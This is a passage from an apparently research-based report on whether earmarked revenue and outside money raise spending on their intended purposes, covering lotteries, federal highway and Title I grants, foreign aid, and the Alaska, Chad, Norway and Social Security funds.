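The newest earmarks use revenue from activities that states have recently legalised. Little systematic research covers them yet, but several cases are well documented.

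In Missouri, the education department has said that an earmark will not add to basic school funding. Voters legalised sports betting in November 2024 after a campaign backed by millions of dollars from the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel promised new money for education. Kaminski reports in *Missouri schools not expecting budget boost despite sports betting revenue* that lawmakers put $6.8 million of betting revenue into the formula that funds school districts in fiscal 2027, but left the formula's total the same as in 2026. Measured against the previous year, pass-through for that money is zero, though the true figure could be higher if lawmakers would otherwise have cut the formula. Lawmakers also assigned $1.6 million to career-readiness tests and a website for parents, which may be additional spending.

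Colorado's legislature could openly move marijuana tax revenue to other uses, so it did not need to keep the money in place and quietly cut other funding for the same purpose. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers use marijuana taxes to lessen budget shortfall* (2026) reports that voters who legalised marijuana in 2012 believed the tax would mostly fund education and enforcement. In the budget for the coming fiscal year, only 11 percent of a projected $220 million goes to the state public school fund. Another 14 percent goes into a discretionary account to help close a $1.5 billion shortfall, and most of the rest goes to a fund that pays for other programmes. Lawmakers had already taken $137 million of marijuana tax for ordinary services during the pandemic.

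When Tennessee legalised online sports betting in 2019, it designated the revenue as a reserve for college scholarships in case the lottery fell short. In 2025 lawmakers moved most of the revenue to a different fund, according to the Manchester Times' *Sports gambling was supposed to create new revenue*.

Governments could also use this kind of money to cut other taxes. Hayes, Kandel and Romero Sarubbi (2026), in *Revenue Diversification or Revenue Substitution?*, looked for this in New Jersey, where towns can tax cannabis businesses, using data from 2016 to 2024. They found that an extra dollar of cannabis revenue per resident was associated with a rise of 0.001 percentage points in the property tax rate, which is practically nothing. The money seems to have stayed in town budgets, but they did not track which services received it.

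Some of the earmarked revenue may not be new. Hayes and colleagues cite research from Washington state that estimated that lower alcohol and tobacco tax collections offset about 40 percent of early cannabis revenue. If the state had earmarked all the cannabis tax for schools, each dollar would have added about 60 cents to the total budget.

### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the estimates that researchers expressed in dollars.

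| Study | Earmark | Rise in spending on the purpose per earmarked dollar | Rise per unlabelled dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novarro, later version | Lotteries for education | $0.79 | $0.43 |
| Evans and Zhang | Lotteries for schools | $0.50–0.70, as funding that reaches districts | about $0.30 |
| Crowley and Hoffer | Income tax for education | $0.56 | $0.30 |
| Crowley and Hoffer | Sales tax for education | $0.23, not distinguishable from zero | $0.30 |
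| Crowley and Hoffer | Sales tax for local governments | $0.83 | $0.13 |
| Crowley and Hoffer | Fuel tax for highways | $0.26, not distinguishable from zero | $0.04 |
| Afonso | Local sales tax for transport | $1.76 | not given |

These figures make earmarks look better than the research as a whole does. Many of the studies that found no gain measured growth rates or compared spending before and after, so they did not produce a figure that could be included here.

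The most serious difficulty in measuring an earmark's effect is that states choose whether to earmark. Clotfelter and Cook (2007), in *Ends and Means in State Lotteries*, explain that lottery supporters must win over voters who will accept gambling only for a good cause. An earmark helps persuade these voters and wins support from the groups that would receive the money. North Carolina legislators filed 44 lottery bills between 1989 and 2005, and only a handful had no earmark. After 2000 the bills began to include preschool, a priority of the governor. A governor who cares about preschool may well increase its funding with or without a lottery, so researchers could mistake the governor's effect for the earmark's.

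Pjesky's figures suggest that this happened widely. Sixteen states started education lotteries, or redirected existing ones to education, between 1977 and 2006. In 1977 these states ranked 32nd on average in education spending per resident. South Carolina ranked 43rd that year but had the fifth-fastest growth over the period, and Georgia ranked 48th and had the sixth-fastest. In many of the sixteen states, spending rose by much more than the lottery brought in. Pjesky's *Should We Put Lotteries for Education on the Honor Roll* had found "strong evidence" that education lotteries raised spending, but the 2013 paper treats the lottery as one part of a larger effort by low-spending states to catch up.

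Before-and-after studies can also understate a lottery's effect. Some states adopt lotteries because their budgets are in trouble. School spending may then fall after the lottery begins, even if the lottery prevented a deeper cut, and the comparison would make the lottery look like a failure.

Two studies, one by Novarro and one by Evans and Zhang, avoid part of this problem by comparing lottery states with each other. This removes differences between states with and without lotteries, but states that earmark may still differ from states that don't. Researchers can make a better comparison when a state changes its rule, because they can follow the same legislature under both arrangements. Missouri moved its lottery profits from the general fund to schools in 1994, and Washington did the same in 2001. Even then, whatever led the legislature to change the rule may also have changed school spending.

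Lotteries are also small. One estimate from the 1980s put them at under 2 percent of the revenue that states raise themselves, with a high of 4.4 percent in Pennsylvania. School budgets rise and fall by more than that for other reasons, such as enrolment and the state of the economy. A real increase of 50 cents in school spending per lottery dollar can easily be too small to detect among these changes, which is one reason studies so often find "no significant effect". Colorado's marijuana tax is smaller still, at about half a percent of the state budget.

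Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. If a label's effect fades, a study of the early years will find a larger gain than a study of later ones. Miller and Pierce (1997), cited by Pjesky, found that education spending fell once lottery money began to flow. Effects can also be delayed, as Bell and colleagues found a gain in higher education appropriations only from the second year. An average over many years, like Evans and Zhang's, can combine an early gain with a later loss.

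Few of these studies could cover a long enough period to include a legislature's later changes to an earmark. Tennessee redirected its betting revenue six years after legalisation. Colorado once gave local governments 10 percent of its marijuana sales tax and later cut their share to 3.5 percent. In 2026 its budget writers planned to end the payments.

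## Do governments cut their own spending when outside money arrives?

A school district that receives a federal grant, or a health ministry that receives foreign aid, usually already has a budget for the same purpose. It can spend the new money as the giver asked and still spend less of its own. Researchers have looked for such cuts in US road and school grants and in aid to poorer countries. Their estimates range from recipients fully offsetting the outside money with cuts to recipients adding money of their own.

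### Highway grants

US states that receive more federal highway money spend more on highways, often by at least a dollar for each dollar of grants. But the states that most want roads may also win the largest grants, as Inman's survey pointed out. Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, gives the example of the Big Dig, a project to put a Boston highway underground. Massachusetts planned the tunnel, and the Speaker of the US House, who represented the state, secured federal money for it.

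To get around this, Knight looked for differences in grants that came from political power. He measured that power by the share of each state's members of Congress who sat on the committees that write highway bills, the share who belonged to the majority party, and their average years in office. South Dakota, for instance, had a member on the House transportation committee and North Dakota did not, and the committee set aside six times as much for projects in South Dakota. The published version, *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (Knight 2002), became the best-known evidence that states cut their own spending when they receive grants. Across 47 states from 1983 to 1997, each grant dollar raised highway spending by only about 12 cents.

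That estimate was fragile, with a margin of error from about −70 to +94 cents. Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, reproduced it and then allowed for national events, such as recessions, that affect every state in the same year. This raised pass-through to about 0.53, and extending the data to 2018 raised it to 1.56. They also found that political power predicts grants only weakly, which can bias the result, so they used the formulas that divide most highway money among states. These formulas depend on facts such as miles of road three years earlier, which a state's current budget can't influence. With this method, pass-through was 1.17.

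The 2009 economic stimulus law gave states about $27 billion for highways and waived the usual requirement that they pay 20 percent of each project's cost. State revenues were also collapsing, so legislators had more reason than usual to withdraw their own road money. Leduc and Wilson (2013), in *Are State Governments Roadblocks to Federal Stimulus?*, compared states that received more with states that received less. In one version of the analysis, they predicted each state's share from a 1944 plan for the interstate highway system. Each grant dollar raised state highway spending by about 80 cents in 2010 and by two to three dollars in total through 2012.

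If Leduc and Wilson are right, national highway spending would have fallen from 2008 to 2011 without the grants. It stayed roughly flat, which many observers took as proof that states had used the grants to replace their own spending. The total of two to three dollars is surprisingly high, and they suggest this may be because federally funded roadworks make other roadworks more worthwhile. They also found that states spent more out of their grants where the public-works industry gave a larger share of political contributions.

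### School grants

Title I, the largest federal programme for schools, gives districts money according to how many poor children they have. Poor districts differ from rich ones in many other ways, so a simple comparison would reveal little about the grant's effect. Gordon (2003), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, instead studied changes in grants caused by new census data. Until the late 1990s, the Title I formula relied on census poverty counts that officials updated once a decade. When the 1990 counts replaced the 1980 counts in 1993, some districts' grants jumped and others' dropped, although actual poverty had hardly changed that year. Gordon calculated how much of the change in each district's grant came from the new counts alone and followed about 7,000 districts for up to three years.

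| Change per extra Title I dollar | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from local sources | −$0.20 | −$0.95 | −$1.21 |
| District's total revenue | +$0.98 | +$0.54 | −$0.04 |
| Spending on instruction | +$1.40 | +$0.96 | +$0.12 |

In the first year, the grant increase added to total revenue. By the third year, local governments had cut their own contribution by about as much as the grant had grown. Inman's survey described this fading effect. State funding did not fall overall, so the cuts were local. The drop in local revenue is statistically clear, but the three-year figure for total revenue has a margin of error of about 90 cents either way, so some lasting gain is possible.

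A classroom aide should help pupils equally whether federal or local money pays her salary. Gordon points out that evaluations that found no improvement among Title I pupils may therefore have studied children who received little extra help, so they don't necessarily show that the help is ineffective.

The programme's introduction in 1965 had a larger effect. Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013), in *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, found that each Title I dollar raised school spending by 50 cents in the average southern district. An earlier version, *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, reports that spending rose by nearly the full dollar in districts with little scope to offset the grant by cutting local taxes.

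A 1999 school finance reform in New Hampshire gave towns large state grants with no conditions on their use. Residents there decide school budgets by a form of direct democracy, and they were free to use the money to cut taxes. The typical district's grant income tripled, according to Lutz's 2006 version of the research. Lutz (2010), in *Taxation with Representation*, found that about 90 cents of each grant dollar went to lower taxes. The state had not told towns to spend more, so the tax cuts broke no promise. The result is close to what standard theory predicts and far from the flypaper effect that most earlier studies had found.

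### Why some grants stuck and others did not

How the money was labeled does not explain these differences. Title I money was legally restricted, yet local governments offset it within three years. The stimulus highway grants raised highway spending, even though they were easier to offset than ordinary grants because states no longer had to match them.

A better explanation is how easily governments or voters could turn the grant into a tax cut, and who would have objected. New Hampshire residents could vote to lower their own taxes. Most Title I districts also had local taxes they could cut, although the southern districts with the least local revenue did not. Road builders, however, had a strong interest in having highway money spent on highways.

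Duration probably matters too. The stimulus was a single payment that states had to commit to projects within 18 months. A state that used it to cut taxes would soon have had to raise them again. A district that expects a larger Title I grant every year until the next census can lower its taxes and leave them there. No study has separated these explanations, and roads differ from schools in other ways. Still, a company's promise to fund job retraining every year for a decade would resemble Title I more than the stimulus.

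### Foreign aid

Governments that receive aid can also rearrange their budgets. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) compared how aid earmarked for a sector and other government revenue affected spending on that sector, much as the lottery studies compared labelled and unlabelled dollars. In 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990, governments that received cheap loans for agriculture, education or energy moved their own money out of those sectors. Only loans for transport and communication went fully to their intended purpose.

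Their results for total government spending depended heavily on which countries they included. In the 14 countries, a dollar of aid raised total spending by 95 cents. In a larger group of 38, it raised spending by 33 cents, and the rest went to tax relief. The sector results cover only loans, because comparable figures for grants did not exist.

Health aid is the most disputed case. In 2010, Lu and colleagues reported in the Lancet that governments cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for every dollar of health aid they received between 1995 and 2006. Their results implied that in the long run governments withdrew about a dollar for each dollar of aid. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) compares the 43-cent figure with another study's estimate of 14 cents in low-income countries.

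The economist Nicolas Van de Sijpe objected that this kind of research miscounts aid that never enters the government's accounts. *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, his summary for the Oxford research centre CSAE, gives the example of a donor that builds a hospital itself. The country gains a hospital, and the government withdraws none of its own money. But the government's recorded health spending does not rise, so a researcher who expects it to rise by a dollar for each aid dollar will wrongly conclude that the government diverted the aid.

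Suppose a country receives $100 million of health aid. Donors spend $60 million of it directly (off-budget) and give $40 million to the health ministry. If the government doesn't change how much of its own money it spends on health, the health spending in its accounts rises by $40 million. A researcher who divides this by the full $100 million gets a pass-through of 0.4, when the true figure is 1. The error can be large, since CSAE reports that off-budget aid is often more than half of the total.

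The correct test for displacement depends on whether aid passes through the government's budget. If aid displaces no government money, a dollar of on-budget aid should raise recorded spending by a dollar, while a dollar of off-budget aid should leave it unchanged. If aid displaces government money fully, recorded spending should stay the same when the dollar is on-budget and fall by a dollar when it is off-budget. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe 2013) applied this test to health and education, using technical assistance, such as foreign advisers, as a proxy for off-budget aid, and found that governments offset little of it. Van de Sijpe also reanalyzed the Lancet data and found that under plausible assumptions about off-budget aid, displacement was often modest or zero, even in the long run.

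*The fungibility of health aid* (2013), a reply, accepts that researchers should separate the two kinds of aid but calls his conclusions overstated and argues that the Lancet data capture on-budget aid well enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about records, and whether a payment that a donor reports making to a government passed through the budget that researchers are measuring. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), some of whom worked on the original study, continued to defend the finding of displacement while calling for better data.

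A newer study supports a middle position. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) covers 105 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2019 and separates aid paid through governments from aid paid through charities and companies. When aid through governments rose, governments' own health spending fell only modestly, and patients' direct payments for care fell slightly. Pass-through doesn't capture the drop in patients' payments. If a donor pays a clinic's bills and the clinic stops charging fees, total health spending may not change, but patients are better off.

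Individual countries can also differ widely from the average. Batniji and Bendavid cite research suggesting that the governments of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand increased their own HIV spending as donors increased theirs. Batniji and Bendavid suspect that governments are less likely to withdraw money when aid extends a programme than when it pays for something the government already funds. The evidence from Georgia's lottery, which paid for new programmes, is consistent with this.

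Some displaced aid may do as much good where it ends up. *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, a review, reports that in the few studies that examined the question, health outcomes did not depend on whether governments had displaced the aid. This is more reassuring for a donor who cares about a country's health in general than for one who promised to help patients with a particular disease.

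### When the money stops

Several large donors have recently cut their aid. If governments withdraw their own money when aid arrives, they might put it back when aid is cut. In the budget model, a government that wants to spend a quarter of its budget on schools and loses a school grant of 5 would cut school spending by 1.25 and other spending by 3.75.

Some US evidence supports this symmetry. Knight cites Gamkhar and Oates (1996), who found no sign that states respond differently to falling grants than to rising ones. About half the districts in Gordon's sample stood to lose Title I money, although her main results combine them with the districts that stood to gain. She also writes that districts that lose money often protect visible programmes, such as preschool, and cut things parents are less likely to notice. A programme can therefore survive the loss of its grant because the district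 cuts another programme instead.

Poorer countries may have much less room to respond to aid cuts. Where donors pay for most of a service, the government would have to find a large sum at once, possibly while its debt payments are rising. Federspiel and Borghi found that higher payments on foreign debt shifted health costs slightly from governments to patients, but their data end in 2019 and so don't cover how governments responded to the recent cuts. *The impact of aid on total government expenditures* found that aid raises total spending less in the short run than in the long run, perhaps because governments first use it to borrow less. If so, the damage from a cut could also take time to appear.

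### How governments can obey the rules and still withdraw money

Congress tried to stop districts from replacing their own money with Title I grants. Under the maintenance-of-effort rule that Gordon describes, a district's state and local revenue could not fall below 90 percent of the previous year's level. Districts could choose to measure revenue in total or per pupil. A district that failed the test lost part of its grant in proportion to the shortfall.

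The 10 percent margin made the rule almost irrelevant. Suppose a district has $10,000 of state and local revenue per pupil and its Title I grant rises by $200 per pupil. It can cut its own revenue by the full $200 and still be $800 above the $9,000 limit. Title I paid for about 2 percent of spending in the average district and just under 10 percent in the 1 percent of districts that relied on it most. Even those districts could replace any one year's increase without breaking the rule. The limit also falls as spending falls, so a district that started at $10,000 could cut by 10 percent every year and still comply, which would bring it to $7,290 per pupil after three years.

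Gordon concluded that stricter enforcement would not have prevented the withdrawal she measured, because most districts were obeying the law.

A "supplement, not supplant" rule instead bars a district from using federal money for something it would otherwise have provided. Federal audits in the early years of Title I had found clear abuses. According to a 1970 complaint, the Bernalillo district in New Mexico charged arts and crafts to Title I "on the theory that it will increase 'small muscle' coordination". Nobody can observe what a district would otherwise have done, so the current test is based on how it shares out money. Under a 2015 law, a district must show that its method gives each Title I school all the state and local money it would get outside the programme.

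This should catch a district that gives its Title I schools less than their share. It would not catch a district that lowers its local tax and shrinks every school's budget by the same formula, which is closer to what Gordon found. The older rules did not reliably catch even unequal treatment within districts. Roza, Miller and Hill (2005), in *How Title I Funds Fit into District Allocation Patterns*, complained that Title I was making up for shortfalls that districts' own allocation practices had created. Two studies of large city districts found no significant rise in total spending at schools that became eligible for Title I, partly because districts moved elsewhere other money meant for disadvantaged pupils.

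The 2009 stimulus also had a maintenance-of-effort rule. Each governor had to certify that the state would maintain its planned transport spending until September 2010. Few people expected this to work, Leduc and Wilson explain, because governors signed several weeks after learning how much their states would receive, and little stopped them from adjusting the plans first. A state that then spent less than it had certified kept its whole grant. It lost only its chance to receive money that other states had failed to use, a pool worth less than 3 percent of a year's highway grants. The grants did add to highway spending, but such a weak rule probably explains little of the increase.

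Stricter state rules may since have moved the problem to budgets they don't cover. *Supplanting or Supplementing?* (Lee, 2026) compares districts just above and just below a poverty rate of 15 percent, where they qualify for an additional Title I grant. Between 2008 and 2017, districts just above the line showed no clear drop in local revenue, but they spent 6 to 7 percent less on buildings and other capital projects, which most maintenance-of-effort rules don't cover.

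Both results are less informative than they look. The additional grant was only about $8 per pupil, and the estimate for local revenue could be off by more than $180 in either direction, so districts could have withdrawn the entire $8 without Lee detecting it. Capital spending fell by about $85 per pupil, roughly ten times the grant, so districts can't simply have been replacing their own money with federal money. Lee's explanation for the gap between the two budgets is plausible, but something else must account for most of the difference in construction spending.

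Aid donors often use a matching rule instead, which requires the government to pay part of the cost. *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* quotes one donor that required the government to contribute at least 25 percent of what the donor gave. Matching guarantees that the government pays something towards the programme, but the government can take that money from another clinic's budget. Officials in Senegal disagreed about whether aid had led the government to spend less of its own money on health.

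Using last year's spending as the baseline is especially difficult in poor countries. Feyzioglu and colleagues note that government revenue there swings widely from year to year, so past spending may be a poor guide to what the government would have spent without the outside money. When several donors fund the same sector, it is also hard to tell which donor's money displaced which government spending.

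### Climate finance without a baseline

Donors who ask recipients to maintain their own spending have not always agreed on a baseline for their own contributions. Rich countries promised "new and additional" climate finance but never specified what it should be additional to, so anyone estimating how much of it was relabelled aid must first choose a baseline.

The Center for Global Development's estimate that $27 billion of the $94.2 billion in 2022 was relabelled assumes that total aid would otherwise have stayed at its 2009 level. If half of the $67.2 billion growth in aid would have happened anyway because donor economies were growing, the promise added only $33.6 billion. Donor pass-through then falls from 0.71 to 0.36, and the relabelled amount rises to $60.6 billion.

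A stricter baseline counts only money above the United Nations target, which is for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid. Most rich countries have never reached that target, so almost none of their climate finance would count as additional. A donor can defend any of these baselines, and the wording of the promise allows all of them.

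## What became of oil revenue and trust funds set aside for the public?

Grants and foreign aid usually add to an existing budget, but a government that receives a very large windfall can put the money in a separate fund before anyone gets used to spending it. Alaska, Chad and Norway did this with oil revenue, and the US government did it with payroll taxes. These funds are the closest precedents for the public funds that some politicians want to build from AI wealth. Most of the oil and payroll tax money reached the funds as planned. Problems arose later, when governments decided how to spend it or how much to borrow elsewhere.

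### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaska expected large oil revenues, and its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income into a new Permanent Fund. The state may use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income, so legislators can't spend it without another constitutional amendment. The fund's earnings have much weaker protection, because they go into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

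The legislature decided in 1980 to pay part of the fund's earnings to residents. The US Supreme Court struck down the first version, which based payments on how long people had lived in Alaska, and the state sent out the first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982. Under the formula in state law, the state adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21 percent of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $3 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $15 billion and the dividend pool $1.575 billion. With 630,000 recipients, each would get $2,500.

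Legislators appropriated money for the dividend every year from 1982. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, they again approved the formula amount, an estimated $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each resident received $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the money transferred automatically under the law, so there was no appropriation for the governor to veto.

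The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) because the state constitution generally forbids earmarks. Its framers had called them "a fiscal evil" because they take spending decisions away from the legislature and governor. A 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the Permanent Fund, but not for money coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

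So the formula had never been binding. Legislators had followed it while oil paid for most state services. Once they needed the fund's earnings, nothing in the constitution stopped them from spending the money.

Since 2018, Alaska has used the fund's earnings to balance its budget as well as to pay dividends (Fortune, 2025). State law sets the annual draw at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. *Overview of the Governor’s FY27 Budget* (Alaska Legislative Finance Division, 2026) calculates a draw of $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027, based on an average balance of about $79.9 billion from 2021 to 2025. That is nearly three times the petroleum revenue expected for the general budget, according to figures in *Overview of the FY2027 Governor’s Budget* (Sanders, 2026). *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes the fund as "completely integrated"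 into the state's revenue system.

The draw rule limits the total withdrawal but doesn't reserve any of it for dividends. Legislators decide the split each year, and they can spend whatever they don't pay residents on schools, health care or anything else. In 2024 they gave residents 25 percent of the draw (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount*, 2024). For the 2026 dividend they set aside $674 million (Alaska Legislative Finance Division, *Transaction Change Detail*, 2026), or about 17 percent of the draw.

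The gap between the formula amount and the payment has grown since the veto. The 2017 figures below come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), the 2025 figures from Fortune, and the 2026 figures from Sanders and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The formula amount for 2016 is estimated from the size of the veto.

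| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid | Share of the formula amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2017 | about $2,350 | $1,100 | 47% |
| 2025 | about $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | about $3,650 | $1,000, plus $200 of "energy relief" | 27%, or 33% with the extra $200 |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982. After inflation, it was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Payments have also varied widely. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022, when the payment included $662 of energy relief. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that dividends tend to be larger in election years, though the $992 payment in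 2020 also came in an election year.

Sanders's figures show why legislators hesitate to pay the full amount. With a $1,000 dividend, the 2027 budget had a projected surplus of $150 million. Paying the formula amount would have cost another $1.68 billion and turned the surplus into a deficit of $1.53 billion. The state's main reserve held just under $3 billion, not enough to cover two such deficits.

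Oil prices then rose because of the US war with Iran. A House committee voted for a dividend of roughly $3,800, which would have used nearly half the reserve, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The full House settled on $1,500 and the Senate on $1,000. Negotiators kept the Senate's figure. They added the $200 to share some of the extra oil revenue, according to KSTK (2026). The governor has proposed writing a "50/50" dividend into the constitution, according to the Alaska Office of Management and Budget (2026). If that means half of the annual draw, each resident would have received about $3,000 in 2026.

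The share of the formula amount that Alaska pays does not measure pass-through. Without the fund, residents might have received no cash at all, so even a $1,000 dividend could be a large gain. The money that legislators kept paid for services that residents use and helped the state manage without an income tax. But the choice changed who benefited. A $2,650 cut in the dividend takes a far larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's because every resident loses the same amount, whereas an income tax would have taken more from the rich.

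### Keeping the dividend from reducing other aid

Poor families could also lose part of the dividend because many welfare programmes pay less to people whose income rises. If a $1,000 dividend caused a family to lose $300 in food stamps, the family would gain only $700 and the government paying for the food stamps would save $300.

Under Alaska Statutes' *Eligibility for public assistance* (2024), the state health department may not count the Permanent Fund dividend as income when it decides who qualifies for need-based aid, unless federal law requires it to. If a recipient would still lose benefits, the state replaces them. The Alaska Department of Health and Social Services' *Permanent Fund Dividend Hold Harmless* (2013) lists the programmes covered as two state programmes, food stamps, and Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled.

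The replacement money comes out of the dividend fund, so other residents pay for it through slightly smaller dividends. An Alaska Legislature analysis put the cost at $27.34 per dividend recipient in 2001. Costs rise when more people need aid. The Alaska Office of Management and Budget asked for another $2.7 million after the number of food stamp cases grew by more than 20 percent in a year. The rule protects the families, but the federal government still saves money, and Alaskans in effect use part of their oil dividend to replace federal benefits.

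### Chad's oil revenue law

Chad accepted much tighter control over how it spent its oil money. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance a $3.7 billion project to develop oilfields in southern Chad and pipe the oil to the coast of Cameroon. In return, the Bank required Chad to pass a law on the use of the revenue. GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* puts the Bank's own lending at $92.9 million, plus $200 million from its private-sector arm.

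Under the 1999 law, the state's oil royalties and dividends went first into a Citibank account in London, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad’s Oil Troubles* explains. Of every $100, the law then assigned $10 to a fund for future generations, $72 to "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads, and $13.50 to the government for general use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil’s Promise Still a Dream*. The remaining $4.50 was for the region that produced the oil. A committee of officials and civil society representatives had to approve the spending.

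The World Bank's involvement was supposed to make Chad keep its promises. *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* sets out the theory that a government will hesitate to break a deal if it could lose future loans from the Bank by doing so. The oil began to flow in 2003, and by 2005 the account held $306 million, the Mail & Guardian reports.

By then the government was facing a rebellion in the east. In December 2005 parliament abolished the future generations fund and doubled the share of revenue that the government could spend without the committee's approval, from 15 to 30 percent. The original 15 percent was calculated after a tenth had gone to the future generations fund, so it came to $13.50 of each $100. According to OGN's *Chad rejects law change objections*, the oil minister told reporters that the government wanted to adapt the law "to the needs of the moment" and was not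 just after the $36 million saved for future generations.

The International Crisis Group reports that parliament also added defence to the list of priority sectors. This may have been the most damaging change, since the government could then legally buy weapons with money reserved for those sectors.

The original law also left room for less visible substitution. It covered royalties and dividends but not the taxes that oil companies paid, so the government could have spent the covered money on schools and moved its tax revenue to the army. The budget model suggests why this might not have freed enough money. Chad was very poor and had little existing school and health spending to withdraw. An earmark of 72 percent of a large new revenue stream would probably have forced the government to spend more on the earmarked sectors than it wanted to, and it would have had to change the rule to spend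 more on a war.

In January 2006 the World Bank suspended its aid to Chad and froze the oil payments. Chad responded by threatening the oil companies, according to the International Crisis Group. The dispute also held up a review of Chad's separate lending programme with the IMF. But the Bank had lost most of its leverage once the companies finished the pipeline, because Chad no longer needed its help to sell oil. In a new agreement with the Bank later in 2006, Chad promised to prioritise spending against poverty. In 2008 Chad repaid the Bank's loans for the project early, and the Bank ended its involvement. The International Crisis Group credits the oil money with helping the government defeat the rebellion in 2009.

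Chad's controls therefore depended on a lender whose loans the government could repay. The offshore account let the Bank freeze the money when Chad changed the law, which would have been much harder if the money had gone straight to the treasury, but the freeze did not get the money spent on public services such as schools.

### Norway's single budget

Norway has saved far more oil money than Alaska or Chad without promising to spend it on anything in particular. Its Government Pension Fund Global is now worth roughly $2 trillion, according to the Hoover Institution. The state's net oil and gas income goes into the fund. Parliament passes one budget for all public spending, and a transfer from the fund covers the part that other revenue does not.

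Suppose oil brings in $50 billion and the rest of the budget is $30 billion short. The government puts $50 billion into the fund and takes $30 billion out, so the fund grows by $20 billion before investment returns. If parliament adds $10 billion of spending without raising taxes, the withdrawal rises to $40 billion and the fund grows by only $10 billion.

Under a spending rule adopted in 2001, the transfer should, over time, equal the fund's expected return after inflation. Norway first assumed a return of 4 percent and lowered this to 3 percent in 2017. For a fund of $2 trillion, 3 percent is $60 billion a year. The government can spend more in a recession and is supposed to spend less in a boom. The rule is a political commitment without constitutional protection, so a future parliament could drop it.

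The transfer mixes with tax revenue in the general budget, and nobody claims to know which services it paid for. Although the fund has "pension" in its name, its money is not reserved for pensions. Supplanting is therefore not the problem it was for the school lotteries. Norway never promised to add money to a particular service, so moving money between services breaks no promise. Its promise is about how much of the oil wealth it will save.

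Norway's promise is easier to check than Alaska's. Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal, but the state has spent heavily from its other savings, which fell from more than $10 billion in 2014 to about $3 billion at the end of 2025. Anyone who looked only at the Permanent Fund would have missed the decline. In Norway, the same overspending would have reduced the main fund.

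### Did Social Security's surpluses save anything?

The US government has twice tried to build up savings for Social Security, the federal pension programme, which pays benefits from a payroll tax. The programme's founders planned a large reserve in 1935, but Congress largely abandoned the idea within four years, according to the Hoover Institution. In 1983, Congress set the payroll tax higher than current benefits required, so that the baby boom generation would pay in advance for part of its own retirement and leave less for younger workers to pay.

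The surpluses went into trust funds. By law, nearly all federal trust funds must lend their surpluses to the government by buying its bonds, as the Congressional Research Service explains. By 2005 the Social Security funds held $1.7 trillion of these bonds, according to Munnell (2005), in *Are the Social Security Trust Funds Meaningful?*

Whether this counts as saving depends on what the rest of the government did with the cash. Suppose the rest of the government runs a deficit of $150 billion and Social Security has a surplus of $50 billion. The government borrows $50 billion from Social Security and $100 billion from the public. If the deficit would have been $150 billion anyway, the surplus has cut borrowing from the public by $50 billion, which is real saving. But if Congress spends an extra $50 billion because of the surplus, or cuts other taxes by that amount, the government still borrows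 $150 billion from the public and has saved nothing, even though the trust fund's balance grows by $50 billion in either case.

The way the government reports its budget may have encouraged the extra spending. Since 1970 politicians have focused on a "unified" budget that combines the trust funds with everything else. In 2012, for example, the rest of the government ran a deficit of $1,176.8 billion and the trust funds a surplus of $89.9 billion, so the unified deficit was $1,086.9 billion. A Congress that aims for a particular unified deficit can spend more whenever the trust funds take in more.

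In *Has the Unified Budget Undermined the Federal Government Trust Funds?*, Nataraj and Shoven (2004) used annual data from 1949 to 2003 to test whether the government saved trust fund surpluses. After adjusting for the state of the economy, wages, interest rates and long-term trends, they found that each extra dollar of surplus was associated with a $1.54 rise in the deficit of the rest of the government. The uncertainty range was $0.56 to $2.53, which suggests that the government saved at most 44 cents of each dollar and possibly nothing. They found no such offset before 1970, when policy focused on a budget that excluded the trust funds. They concluded that the government had spent the surpluses or returned them to taxpayers.

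*Is the Social Security Trust Fund Worth Anything?* (Smetters, 2003), an earlier study of Social Security alone, found an even larger offset of $2.76 per dollar. Smetters suggests that two political parties compete by promising voters a share of the reported surplus, and that voters don't realise it includes Social Security money. Smetters also warns that the data cover few years and urges caution in interpreting the results.

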